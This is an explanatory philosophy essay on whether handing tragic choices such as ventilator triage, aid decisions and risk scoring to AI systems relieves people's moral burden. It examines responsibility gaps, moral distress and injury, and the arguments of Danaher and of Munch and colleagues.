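# How delegating tragic decisions to AI affects human responsibility and moral burden

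## Tragic choices, moral distress and moral injury

A tragic choice is one in which a person cannot meet every moral claim on her, and the claim she sets aside keeps its force. A doctor faces one when two patients need the same bed, as does a commander when the only way to stop an attack will also kill bystanders. People who make such choices can carry guilt and distress afterwards, sometimes for years, and others may demand that they explain themselves. Delegating all or part of the choice to a machine might change the guilt and distress or the demand for an explanation, and philosophers, clinicians and military researchers disagree about whether the change would be for the better. Most of the concepts they use are older than AI and come from moral philosophy, nursing ethics and the psychiatry of war veterans.

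In a hypothetical case, an intensive care unit has one free ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will each die without it. No other hospital can lend a machine, and there is no time to wait. The physician on duty has to decide which patient gets the ventilator.

### Whether the physician faces a real dilemma

Ordinarily a physician has a duty to try to save each of her patients. Some philosophers hold that when she can save only one, she no longer has two duties, and so does nothing wrong by letting the other patient die. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) considers a physician with two patients of the same age and sets out two arguments for that view.

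One starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Write $A$ for ventilating the 50-year-old, $B$ for ventilating the 80-year-old, $O$ for "she ought to" and $C$ for "she can". The full derivation, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, goes like this:

1. She ought to save each patient: $O(A)$ and $O(B)$.
2. She cannot save both: $\neg C(A \wedge B)$.
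3. If she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both: $O(A \wedge B)$. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration.
4. If she ought to do both, she can do both. By step 2 she cannot, so it is false that she ought to: $\neg O(A \wedge B)$.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Something has to go, and opponents of dilemmas give up step 1.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected step 3 instead. He argued that anyone in the physician's position thinks she ought to save each, just as she can save either one alone, but not that she ought to save both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with the diagnosis but objects that Williams rejected too much. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at seven and another at ten, and can easily do so, then she surely ought to meet both. Beirlaen therefore lets duties combine only when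 it is possible to fulfil them together. This rule combines Mary's promises but not the physician's duties, so the physician can have both duties without contradiction.

A stronger version of the argument needs neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". If the physician ventilates the 80-year-old, she necessarily leaves the 50-year-old without a machine. Suppose that a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever it unavoidably involves. Then her duty to ventilate the 80-year-old is also a duty not to ventilate the 50-year-old. But she has a duty to ventilate the 50-year-old too, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply that a duty to do something does not always extend to what it involves. They may be right, but unless they have a reason for saying so besides the dilemmas themselves, the disagreement remains unresolved.

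The other argument compares outcomes. Hospitals and health economists sometimes count quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how healthy they are. On this view, if the ventilator would give the 50-year-old twenty such years and the 80-year-old four, the duty to save the younger patient outweighs the duty to save the older one, and the lesser duty lapses. Danaher calls this kind of calculation simplistic, since the rules for real triage are more contested. But even if everyone accepted the figures, they would establish only which patient the physician should choose. Concluding that the other patient no longer has a claim on her is a further step, and Williams attacked that step.

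In a 1965 essay, reissued online as *Ethical consistency* (2009), Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Danaher illustrates the comparison with a man who believes both that he married on a Friday and that he married on 18 November 2017. When a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, he stops believing it was a Friday. Another man wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university in New York. He goes to Aruba and enjoys it, but still wonders about New York. Williams thought that duties, like desires, survive a decision against them, so a physician who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other.

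A moral remainder is whatever is still owed or regretted after a choice, even a justified one. The philosopher Lisa Tessman, on whom Danaher also draws, gives two reasons to expect remainders to be common. First, values such as life, freedom and equality cannot be measured on a single scale, so a gain in one does not compensate for a loss in another. Second, people are not interchangeable, so saving the 50-year-old does not fulfil a duty to the 80-year-old. Tessman adds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that breaking them causes a loss that no one should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. When two such requirements conflict, the person who must choose between them fails morally whatever she does.

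Critics accept that the physician will feel terrible but dispute what the feeling proves. Remorse, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but rightly deny having wronged him. So anyone who infers a real dilemma from the physician's *remorse* has already assumed that she did wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, challenges Williams on a related point, arguing that if one reason has defeated another, we still need an explanation of why a person should regret not acting on the defeated reason.

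These objections seem to work against the stronger claim, that the physician does wrong either way, but much less well against the weaker one. Even people who deny that moral dilemmas exist accept that someone who justifiably breaks a promise may owe an apology or amends. On that view, the physician can be right to choose the 50-year-old and still owe the other family an honest account. Danaher falls back on a still weaker claim. He suggests it may be enough that the values *seem* plural to the person choosing, or that she is unsure how to rank them, because her doubt will remain whatever rule she adopts.

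That fallback conflates moral remainder with moral burden. A remainder is what is owed or worth regretting, and it could exist without anyone feeling it. Moral burden is the guilt, regret and distress that a person actually carries for a tragic choice. A sleeping pill might lighten the burden, but the person would still owe the other family just as much.

### The lorry driver

Williams's best-known example concerns a burden without fault. A lorry driver, driving carefully, hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Everyone who sees it regrets the death, but the driver also regrets that *he* killed the child. Williams named this feeling agent-regret. Friends will rightly try to console the driver by saying he could not have helped it. Yet people would think a little less of him if he accepted this at once and felt no more than a passenger in the cab.

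In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz distinguishes agent-regret from guilt and ordinary regret. Guilt is about one's own action and involves fault. Ordinary regret can be about anything, including other people's actions. Agent-regret is about one's own action but requires no fault. Wojtowicz also argues that a person can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. In his example, a member of a firing squad believes that the convict deserved to die but is still troubled that he fired one of the bullets. The old practice of loading one rifle with a blank makes sense only if marksmen can feel this way, since the blank does nothing for the convict but lets each marksman suppose that he didn't fire a bullet.

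Unlike the driver, who had no idea that anything bad was coming, the physician chooses knowing that one patient will die. Wojtowicz largely sets such choices aside as more complicated, though he thinks his account extends to them. If it does, the physician may think the allocation was correct, wish for no other outcome, and still be troubled that she was the one who made the decision. Delegation looks best suited to removing this part of the burden, though whether anyone should want to remove it is a separate question.

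### Moral distress

In health care, a related experience is called moral distress. Andrew Jameton, writing about nurses in 1984, said that it arises when someone knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it almost impossible to do. For example, a nurse may believe that further treatment only prolongs a dying patient's suffering but have to continue it because a physician ordered it.

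Jameton deliberately distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, where a person does not know which principles apply, and from moral dilemmas, where clear principles conflict. According to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025), he thought talk of dilemmas softened the criticism nurses wanted to make of their institutions and colleagues, and he wanted a term that would direct attention there. However, his original definition excludes a physician who is torn over the ventilator. It covers a nurse on the same ward who is convinced that age should not count but must follow a protocol that counts it.

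Many later writers have found this too narrow. *Moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) reviewed 58 papers that proposed or refined an understanding of the term. In 25, the constraint had to come from outside the person, usually from the institution. Another 19 also accepted constraints within the person, such as a lack of courage. The remaining 14 also allowed distress from dilemmas or uncertainty. *The normative and evaluative status of moral distress in health care contexts*, by Nyholm, summarises one of the broad definitions, by Stephen Campbell, Connie Ulrich and Christine Grady, as covering any negative attitude people have towards themselves because they see themselves as taking part in a morally undesirable situation.

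Interviews with staff support widening the definition of moral distress somewhat. The nurses in *What is ‘moral distress’ in nursing?* seemed distressed both by conflicts that had a right answer and by dilemmas in Tessman's sense. Staff in *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* described pandemic rules on family visits in similar terms, since keeping relatives out protected the ward but failed the patient.

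Brown and Solbakk keep the idea of constraint but drop the requirement that someone imposed it. They define moral distress as the anguished or panicked sense that one cannot do what one takes to be morally required. The constraint may come from a hospital policy that managers could change, or from the human condition, in which case there is nothing to fix. This definition has the advantage of covering the ventilator case, where the physician feels bound to save both patients and cannot. It also retains what most of the definitions share, the distress of having to act, or stand by, against one's own moral judgment.

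Jameton later divided moral distress into two phases. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety people feel when they meet the obstacle. Reactive distress is what they feel when they have not acted on their initial distress. Nursing writers sometimes call reactive distress moral residue. It belongs with the burden rather than the remainder because it is a feeling.

### Moral injury, burnout and post-traumatic stress

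The idea of moral injury comes from war. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of Vietnam, found that post-traumatic stress disorder did not explain what was wrecking some of their lives. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article on autonomous weapons, presents Shay's definition alongside its main rival. Shay defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Brett Litz and colleagues attributed it to transgression, which includes doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. The difference matters for delegation. Firing on the wrong people is a transgression, and a soldier may also feel betrayed if a system her commanders gave her did the firing.

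The ventilator case could produce either injury, or neither. The physician might come to believe that she abandoned a patient, or that the hospital betrayed her by failing to buy enough machines and leaving her to deal with the result. Bornemann-Cimenti, Szilagyi and colleagues (2026) note in *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* that people who acted against their own standards tend to condemn themselves, witnesses tend to feel anger, helplessness or disgust, and people who feel betrayed lose trust in leaders and institutions. One episode can involve all of these.

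Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues also compare moral injury with the conditions that people most often confuse with it.

| Condition | What brings it on | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Job demands that exceed a person's resources over a long period | Exhaustion, detachment, a reduced sense of accomplishment |
| Moral distress | A constraint on doing what one judges right | Frustration, anger, anxiety |
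| Moral injury | Transgression or betrayal of deep moral beliefs | Guilt, shame, loss of trust, loss of meaning |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence | Fearful re-experiencing, avoidance, constant alertness |

The distinctions affect what kind of help a physician needs. Rest and a lighter workload may help one who is burnt out, but they will do little for one who believes she took part in a wrong. She may need someone in authority to acknowledge the wrong and change the conditions that led to it. Moral distress may lift once the constraint is removed, but moral injury remains. However, Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues warn that these conditions usually overlap and that several of the contrasts are rules of thumb.

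### How researchers measure them

Moral distress can be measured with a single question. In *Addressing clinician moral distress*, Palmer, Mccullough and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians in US veterans' hospitals to rate their distress during the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic on a five-level scale from none to severe. About 81 per cent reported at least some distress, and 23 per cent called it intense or severe. But only 323 of the 3,396 clinicians invited took part, and specialists in geriatrics and palliative care were heavily over-represented, so the percentages are a poor guide to clinicians in general. The written answers, in which clinicians blamed restrictions on visitors and shortages of resources, among other things, may be more useful.

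Many more instruments measure moral injury. A review cited by VanderWeele and colleagues counted 22 in military populations alone. Some measure exposure, meaning whether a person did, witnessed or suffered something potentially injurious. Others measure symptoms such as guilt, shame, lost trust and difficulty forgiving oneself, and some measure both. The best known include the Moral Injury Events Scale, the Moral Injury Questionnaire and, for hospitals, the Moral Injury Symptom Scale for Healthcare Professionals. A high exposure score does not show lasting harm, so two studies that both report "moral injury" may have measured different things.

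Recent reviews have not settled the definitions of moral distress and moral injury. VanderWeele and colleagues propose placing both on one spectrum. They define moral distress as distress from an experience that shakes a person's sense that she, other people or institutions are good, or shakes her beliefs about right and wrong. Moral injury is the same distress when it persists. Their definition requires no transgression, so a dilemma with no right way out can cause moral injury. Palmer and colleagues, by contrast, treat moral distress as a separate and milder precursor. *Moral Distress, Disempowerment, and Responsibility* (2025) makes the more basic objection that working definitions of moral distress usually fail to separate it from similar reactions to stress.

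Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues started from 2,765 publications and mapped which works later authors cite together. They found that research on veterans and research on health workers had developed partly in parallel. The clinical studies share no formal consensus definition. Papers introducing questionnaires were unusually prominent, which the reviewers read as a sign that the instruments have shaped the field at least as much as theory has. The healthcare scale includes items on religious or spiritual struggle, which may not mean the same thing to a secular European nurse as to an American veteran. The reviewers also object to samples of undifferentiated "healthcare workers", since a physician may be responsible for a decision while a nurse cares for the patient afterwards. Such samples are a serious defect in a study of delegation, because a machine that takes over the decision changes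 the physician's job much more than the nurse's.

### Feeling responsible, being responsible and being held responsible

The lorry driver feels responsible for the child's death. A court may find that he is not to blame, and the child's parents may blame him anyway. An AI system could change any one of these without changing the others.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person believes she is, whether or not she is right. On standard theories, whether she is actually responsible depends on some combination of causing the outcome, intending it, having control and knowing what she was doing. She is held responsible when other people blame her, punish her or demand compensation. Accountability, the requirement to explain an outcome to others and face the consequences, is part of being held responsible.

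Philosophers disagree about whether being responsible depends on being held responsible, or the reverse. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of holding one another responsible, including resentment and blame, determine who *is* responsible. Opponents reply that small children would not be responsible even if most people began to blame them. Defenders of Strawson's approach answer that the blame must also be fitting. The disagreement affects how experiments are interpreted. If researchers find that people blame a robot, Strawson's defenders can treat this as evidence about the rules for responsibility, while his opponents would treat it as evidence about what people believe, which could be mistaken.

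Tessman's *Moral distress in health care* (2020) argues that health workers' distress can be fitting, because it correctly represents their own action as a wrongdoing, but that blaming them for a failure they could not avoid would be unfair. In the ventilator case, the physician would be right to feel that she failed the 80-year-old, and the family would be wrong to punish her for it. A critic who denies that she did anything wrong will reject the first claim but can still accept the second.

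### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation can mean anything from asking a system's opinion to leaving the decision entirely to it. Four degrees are worth distinguishing in the ventilator case.

1. The system advises. It estimates each patient's chance of survival and recommends the 50-year-old. The physician weighs the recommendation and decides.
2. The system narrows the options. It shows the physician only those patients whose predicted survival passes a threshold. The 80-year-old falls below it, and one name appears on the screen.
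3. The system decides unless overridden. It assigns the ventilator to the 50-year-old, and staff connect the machine unless the physician objects in time.
4. The system decides alone. It assigns the ventilator, staff carry out the assignment, and nobody on the ward can change it.

Military writers use a coarser scale. Alexander explains that a person "in the loop" decides at each stage what a weapon does, a person "on the loop" can intervene while the weapon carries out most of the steps, and a weapon with the person "out of the loop" runs the whole sequence itself. Deciding unless overridden corresponds roughly to the second arrangement and deciding alone to the third. The scale has no obvious place for a system that narrows the options. This omission matters because a tragic choice can most easily go unnoticed when a system does this. The physician who sees one name may feel no burden,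 even though someone chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier and with no particular patient in mind.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the system decides alone, and a large literature on this problem has grown from two early papers. In 2004 Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning from experience after they leave the factory. When an ordinary machine fails, people hold its designer or operator responsible, because those people controlled how it would behave. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some of a learning machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He called this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fittingly be held responsible for the harm. In his view, society could either accept such harms or give up the machines. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In Oimann and Tollon's summary, the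 weapon he describes is too autonomous for its developers and commanders to be held responsible for what it does, but too limited to bear responsibility itself. Because just war requires that someone be responsible for deaths, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. A ventilator system that had learned its own rule for choosing between patients would raise the same difficulty. Some philosophers deny that any gap would exist, however, and Danaher argues that a gap can be welcome in tragic choices.

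## The case for letting machines take tragic choices

Most writers on responsibility gaps treat them as a defect to repair or avoid. Danaher thinks this is sometimes a mistake. In his view, when a choice is tragic, people may do better to hand it to a machine and leave the resulting gap open. He presents this as a moderate corrective to the prevailing opinion, and claims only that *some* gaps are welcome. His argument runs roughly as follows:

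1. Tragic choices are common, and they leave a moral remainder whichever way they go.
2. People cope by denying the tragedy, by delegating the choice or by taking responsibility for it, and each of these has costs.
3. A major cost of delegating to another person is that this person then carries the moral burden.
4. A machine can make the choice without suffering from it.
5. The burden lifts only if nobody has to answer for the machine's choice afterwards. If others trace the result back to whoever put the machine in charge, that person carries the burden instead.
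6. So people sometimes have good reason to delegate a tragic choice to a machine and accept a responsibility gap.

Danaher uses everyday examples as well as ventilators to show that tragic choices are common. In one, a donor gives to a deworming charity abroad instead of a homelessness charity at home. She may be convinced that deworming does more good per dollar, but she knows her gift does nothing for the people sleeping rough nearby. *The Case for Outsourcing Morality to AI*, The Broodle's repost of an essay Danaher wrote for general readers in 2023, adds the example of a parent who has to miss one child's piano recital to attend the other's soccer match.

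Examples like these make tragic choices seem common but also bearable. Few parents need a machine to relieve them of deciding whether to miss a child's recital. The argument therefore applies only to tragic choices that are also a heavy burden. There would still be many of these, including decisions about triage and about how to divide public money between hospitals.

### Denying, delegating and taking responsibility

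Danaher calls denying the tragedy "illusionism." People who say they care about the climate still take international flights by keeping their concern and their flying separate in their minds. The physician with one ventilator would be doing something similar if she told herself that the 80-year-old never had a real claim to it. This would spare her distress and help her treat the next patient. Danaher takes that benefit seriously, because someone who went over every past choice might become unable to make another. But illusionism depends on self-deception, and it is fragile, since one conversation with the 80-year-old's daughter could end the physician's illusion.

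Danaher also classes philosophical arguments against the existence of moral dilemmas as a sophisticated form of illusionism. This seems unfair to the philosophers who make them, since they dispute whether the tragedy is real.

Delegation is familiar from law and medicine. Danaher borrows an account of it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that legal authorities serve people by doing some of their moral reasoning for them. If two farmers agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what fairness requires, an arbitrator can help by drawing a boundary, which they can follow without settling what fairness means. Only telling them to divide the field fairly would leave them where they started.

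The arbitrator still has to do the reasoning, however, which can be painful in harder cases. Danaher gives the example of content moderators, whom social media companies employ to review violent and abusive posts. They spare everyone else from seeing this material but suffer considerably themselves. Rebecca Crootof, a law scholar who reviewed Danaher's paper for Jotwell in 2022, thinks similar arguments apply to drone operators and to staff who review police body-camera footage.

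The moderator example shows that people can shift suffering onto others, but it is weak evidence that choosing causes the suffering. Much of a moderator's distress presumably comes from what she has to watch, and a machine that watched it for her would help even if every decision were easy. A hospital committee that decides which patients get ventilators would be a better test. Another drawback of delegation is that people who never make hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

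Danaher calls the remaining strategy responsibilisation. The physician makes the decision herself, acknowledges what was lost and lives with it. Many people would admire her for this, and Danaher understands why, but he worries about how others will respond. Since a tragic choice always leaves some claim unmet, somebody will always have a grievance and somebody would always have chosen differently. Critics can easily mistake their disagreement with her for evidence that she did wrong, and then blame or punish her. Danaher adds that philosophers sceptical of free will have documented how readily people blame one another and how often they ignore mitigating circumstances. He thinks these philosophers have a point even if one rejects their wider conclusions.

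### Why the duty matters more than the blame

Philosophers distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which concerns blame, punishment and compensation for what has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what someone has a duty to take on. Danaher says much of the benefit of delegation comes from removing forward-looking responsibility.

Suppose a hospital promises never to discipline a physician for her triage decisions. She still has a duty to make them, and she lies awake because the decisions were hers. If a system assigns the ventilators instead, and everyone accepts that allocation is not part of her job, blaming her would make no sense because she no longer has a duty to choose.

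The relief Danaher describes therefore depends on how much of the decision is delegated. If a system only advises the physician, the choice remains hers. If it decides unless she overrides it, she still has to decide whether to object, and she may find that just as hard. Her relief is complete only when the system decides alone, but that is also when the patients' families would have most difficulty finding anyone to answer them.

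Danaher does not fully address the fact that the physician has a duty to each patient as well as a duty to choose. Delegation most plausibly removes only the duty to choose. Danaher's first premise, taken from Williams, is that a duty to a patient survives a decision against it, and it is hard to see why that duty would survive the physician's decision but lapse when a machine makes the same one. Delegation might spare her the burden of having made the choice, but she could still feel that someone in her care died without treatment. Somebody at the hospital would also still owe the family an honest account. Danaher's argument therefore seems stronger as a claim about part of the moral burden than about the moral remainder.

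### Danaher's limits

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, although he thinks many decisions about scarce public resources qualify. He also wants people to openly discuss beforehand whether a choice really is tragic, because a company could otherwise call an ordinary decision tragic to hide its own part in it.

He would delegate only to a system that people have reason to think is reliable and that engages with the moral trade-offs in the choice. A hospital can check a system's survival predictions against what happened to its patients, but it cannot check in the same way whether the system was right to prefer a younger patient to an older one, because tragic choices have no agreed answer. In the essay that The Broodle reposted, Danaher sets a lower standard, asking only that machines not be obviously worse than people at such decisions. He also suggests periodically reviewing and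 auditing the decision to delegate.

Danaher does not want people to delegate so much that they stop exercising moral agency, which he regards as a virtue. He says the right balance will vary between societies and individuals. He also assumes that the machine feels no distress. If a future system did suffer over its choices, delegating to it would move the burden, as delegating to a person does, and his argument would not apply.

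### Whether a lottery would do as well

If the aim is to spare people a terrible choice, drawing lots may be enough. Danaher discusses three sailors on a raft that will sink under their combined weight. If one goes overboard, the other two may live. Drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky argue that institutions should sometimes use lotteries when the claims on each side seem equally strong and time is short.

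Danaher accepts this but replies that machines can help to run lotteries, especially large ones. He adds that people often want someone or something to weigh the considerations, because the claims are unequal or too numerous for a person to keep in view. His example is dividing money between several hospital systems or medical technologies.

His point about running lotteries does little for the wider argument. A random-number generator is a machine, but its designers know exactly what it will do with the entries, so it has little in common with the learning systems that worried Matthias. His point about weighing is stronger, and some invented figures show why. Suppose that the 50-year-old has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with the ventilator and the 80-year-old has a 30 per cent chance. Over 100 such pairs, a fair coin would save about 45 people:

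$$50 \times 0.6 + 50 \times 0.3 = 45$$

In every 100 pairs of patients, always choosing the likelier survivor would save about 60 people. A lottery that gave the 50-year-old twice the 80-year-old's chance of winning would save about 50, and a fair coin would save about 45. Losing 15 more people per 100 pairs is a lot to accept in order to spare physicians the decision.

However, a hospital could also save the 60 with a one-line rule if someone could estimate each patient's chances. A machine might make better estimates, but the hospital could use them as advice without letting the machine decide alone. Danaher's argument is stronger where no short rule would work, as in his hospital funding example.

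Lotteries give him some indirect support. People who accept a fair draw accept a death or a loss without demanding that anybody answer for who lost, partly because a draw is easy to understand. The 80-year-old's family could learn in one sentence that both patients had the same chance, and could check that it was true, which they could not do with a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

### COMPAS and explicit trade-offs

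A further objection is that machines add to the moral burden of tragic choices by forcing people to spell them out. The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that several American states used to score how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend. Officials used the scores in decisions about bail and parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had given high risk scores to black people more often than to white people.

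The company that made COMPAS disputed the finding, and several academic teams took up the question. As Danaher explains, one lesson of the debate was that a system cannot satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. In an invented example, a system treats two groups identically in two respects. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it labels high-risk go on to reoffend, and 60 per cent of those who reoffend had been labelled high-risk.

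| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positives as a share of those who do not reoffend | 40% | 10% |

A law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a law-abiding member of group B, because more people in group A reoffend. To remove this difference, the designers would have to let the label mean different things in the two groups or catch a smaller share of reoffenders in one of them. Either change would be unfair in another way.

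Judges who decide without an algorithm face the same conflict, but they can settle it without noticing. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that this favours algorithms, because writing one forces people to state a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden, along with any discrimination in it. If they are right, though, delegation might increase the burden of tragic choices, because a physician can say that she looked at both patients and used her judgment, while someone who programs a triage system may have to specify how large a difference in age should outweigh a given difference in the chance of survival.

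Danaher concedes part of this objection. He could perhaps have conceded less, because making a trade-off explicit also changes who faces it and when. The programmer chooses a general rule in advance, which may be easier to live with than choosing between two people at the bedside. Danaher instead points out that designers can also build systems that combine many considerations into one decision without making the weighting clear. Some machine-learning systems inherently work this way. He suggests that people might prefer such a system for a tragic choice because its opacity keeps the drawbacks of delegation small.

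### What opacity costs

This is the least convincing part of Danaher's paper. It conflicts with his own requirement that a system engage with the moral trade-offs, because people need a way to check that it does. An auditor could check without understanding the system's inner workings, by giving it hundreds of pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in age and chance of survival and recording which ones get the ventilator. If the results showed that the system treats ten years of age as equivalent to five percentage points of survival, the trade-off would be explicit again. If the hospital never ran the test, it would have no grounds for trusting the system with the choice. People therefore seem unable to have both the comfort of not knowing and the assurance Danaher asks for.

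The proposal also comes close to illusionism, which Danaher considers the least attractive of the three strategies. The trade-off still exists inside an opaque system, and people feel better because they cannot see it.

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, two American legal scholars, described the appeal of this kind of concealment in *Tragic Choices* (1978), long before anyone proposed using a machine for it. They distinguished deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who receives it. A government that pays for too few dialysis machines has in effect decided that some patients will die, but the deaths look like the result of a natural shortage. Choosing between patients is harder to disguise. To make that choice, societies have used markets, lotteries, custom and bodies such as juries, which reach a verdict without giving reasons. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that no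 method stays acceptable for ever, because people eventually notice which value it sacrifices and the society moves on to another method.

Like a jury, an opaque triage system gives no reasons. But a jury comes from the community and decides one case, while a triage system may apply the same hidden weighting to thousands of patients. Anyone with the records could then find the pattern. If Calabresi and Bobbitt were right about juries and lotteries, the relief an opaque system provides would probably be temporary, and the public might be angrier because the weighting had been hidden from them.

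Patients and their families would bear most of the harm in the meantime. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss diagnostic systems whose reasoning even the programmers cannot interpret. They note that if informed consent includes a right to hear how a clinical team reached its recommendation, using such a system can violate that right. A hospital also cannot find out what caused a particular error, so it cannot instruct the system to avoid the same mistake with similar patients. In the ventilator case, the 80-year-old's family could not learn whether the decision was based on age or on a wrongly entered blood test result, so they could hardly challenge a mistake.

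A hospital might reduce the conflict by hiding the trade-offs from the physician but showing them to regulators and, on request, to families. The physician would still be spared the choice. This would protect patients better than Danaher's opaque system, but it would lose most of the benefit he hoped to gain from opacity, because somebody would again have to defend how the trade-offs were weighted.

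### Anna and Dora

Danaher's argument depends on a choice being tragic and on people finding it painful. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps without either assumption. They start from the philosopher Victor Tadros's claim that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. If he is right, preventing people from becoming responsible for wrongs benefits them, and a machine can do this by taking over their decisions.

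Being responsible for a wrong is often bad because of what follows, such as guilt, dismissal or lost friends. Munch and colleagues call this derivative badness. They also think that being responsible for a wrong is bad in itself, and they support this more controversial claim with a story. You learn that your daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with a woman called Dora. Their injuries are equally severe. One woman wrongfully attacked the other, who fought back in permissible self-defence, but nobody yet knows who attacked whom. You should surely hope that Anna was not the attacker.

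It seems right to hope, for Anna's sake, that she did not start the fight, even if the attacker will never be punished. In one version of the story, the security footage is corrupted, neither woman remembers the fight, and no one will ever find out who started it. You may still fear that a violent character will get her into trouble later. In the final version, both women die, and only you ever see the forensic evidence. If you would still hope that the evidence clears Anna, you seem to believe that being responsible for a wrong made her life go worse, even though nothing further could happen to her because of it.

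The story is persuasive about violent attacks, but it is less clear how far the intuition extends. An unprovoked attack expresses contempt for the victim, while an official who misreads a form may just be tired. A parent who learned that her dead daughter had once wrongly refused someone's benefit claim might be sorry about it without thinking that it made her daughter's life worse.

Munch and colleagues claim only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for responsibility gaps, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. They accept that avoiding gaps may be best in most real cases. They also assume that gaps exist and that a government can create them deliberately, and other philosophers dispute both assumptions.

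### Ten thousand aid claims

In their main case, a government must decide whether to employ officials to process applications for financial aid from people of modest means or let an AI system decide alone. They ask readers to assume that the officials and the system are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of error.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for aid and that 3 per cent are wrongly refused, whether officials or a machine decide. There are 40 officials, who each handle 250 claims and make at least one wrongful refusal. Suppose also that Munch and colleagues are right about the responsibility gap, so that nobody is responsible for the machine's individual refusals.

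| | Officials decide | Machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly refused aid | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusals for which an official is responsible | 300 | 0 |
| People responsible for at least one wrongful refusal | 40 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused applicants with nobody to answer them | 0 | 300 |

The applicants lose the same amount of money in both columns. When the machine decides, 40 officials avoid becoming wrongdoers, which Munch and colleagues count as a gain, but 300 applicants lose the chance to hold anyone to account. The officials are also better off than the applicants, who came to the government because they were short of money. Weighing the two effects requires a judgment about how bad each one is, which the argument does not include.

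The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. If 200 of the officials' refusals were honest mistakes based on misleading documents, many people would say that only the other 100 were wrongs in the sense that matters for Anna. All 300 applicants would still have nobody to answer them if the machine decided. The government could let them appeal to a human officer, but the officers could also do wrong, which would remove some of the machine's advantage.

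Munch and colleagues consider the objection that officials also do good. If being responsible for a wrong makes a life go worse, being responsible for a correct decision may make it go better, and the machine takes away both. They reply that right and wrong need not count equally. Compare judging two job applications correctly with judging three correctly and rejecting a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. If each correct decision is worth 10 points and each wrong one costs 10, the totals are the same, yet most people would rather be responsible for the two correct decisions alone. They add that even if right and wrong did count equally, officials who were correct only 40 per cent of the time would do themselves more harm than good:

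$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2 \text{ points per decision}$$

Neither reply helps much with the aid claims. At a 3 per cent error rate, the same calculation gives a gain of 9.4 points per decision, which favours the officials. There are 9,700 correct decisions and 300 wrongful refusals, so the result would reverse only if being responsible for one wrongful refusal were more than 32 times as bad as being responsible for one correct decision is good. The job applications example shows only that one prejudiced rejection outweighs one correct decision. Munch and colleagues could answer that correct decisions matter mostly because they avoid wrong ones, and so have little positive value of their own. That is plausible for routine paperwork but seems less so for a physician's decisions, and Munch and colleagues acknowledge that many people find purpose in making difficult decisions well.

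Munch and colleagues also discuss whether it is paternalistic to take decisions away from people for their own good. A doctor replaced by a machine so that she could never wrong a patient might well feel insulted. They reply that the benefit to her could still be real, even if respect for her wishes is reason enough not to impose it.

### Where the two arguments part

The two arguments recommend delegation in different cases. Munch and colleagues describe two racist employees, Smith and Jones, who reject black job applicants. Smith enjoys it and Jones no longer cares. Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with a machine, because they face no dilemma and carry no burden. According to Munch and colleagues, a machine would improve the lives of both men by keeping them from further wrongs. (The applicants' interests would be a more pressing reason, provided that the machine did not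 share the prejudice, and the two men would still be racists.)

The arguments also differ on whether the blame is deserved. Danaher thinks that blaming someone for a tragic choice is often unfair, so the gap protects people from blame they do not deserve. Munch and colleagues think that even when the blame is entirely deserved, the person would have been better off never incurring it.

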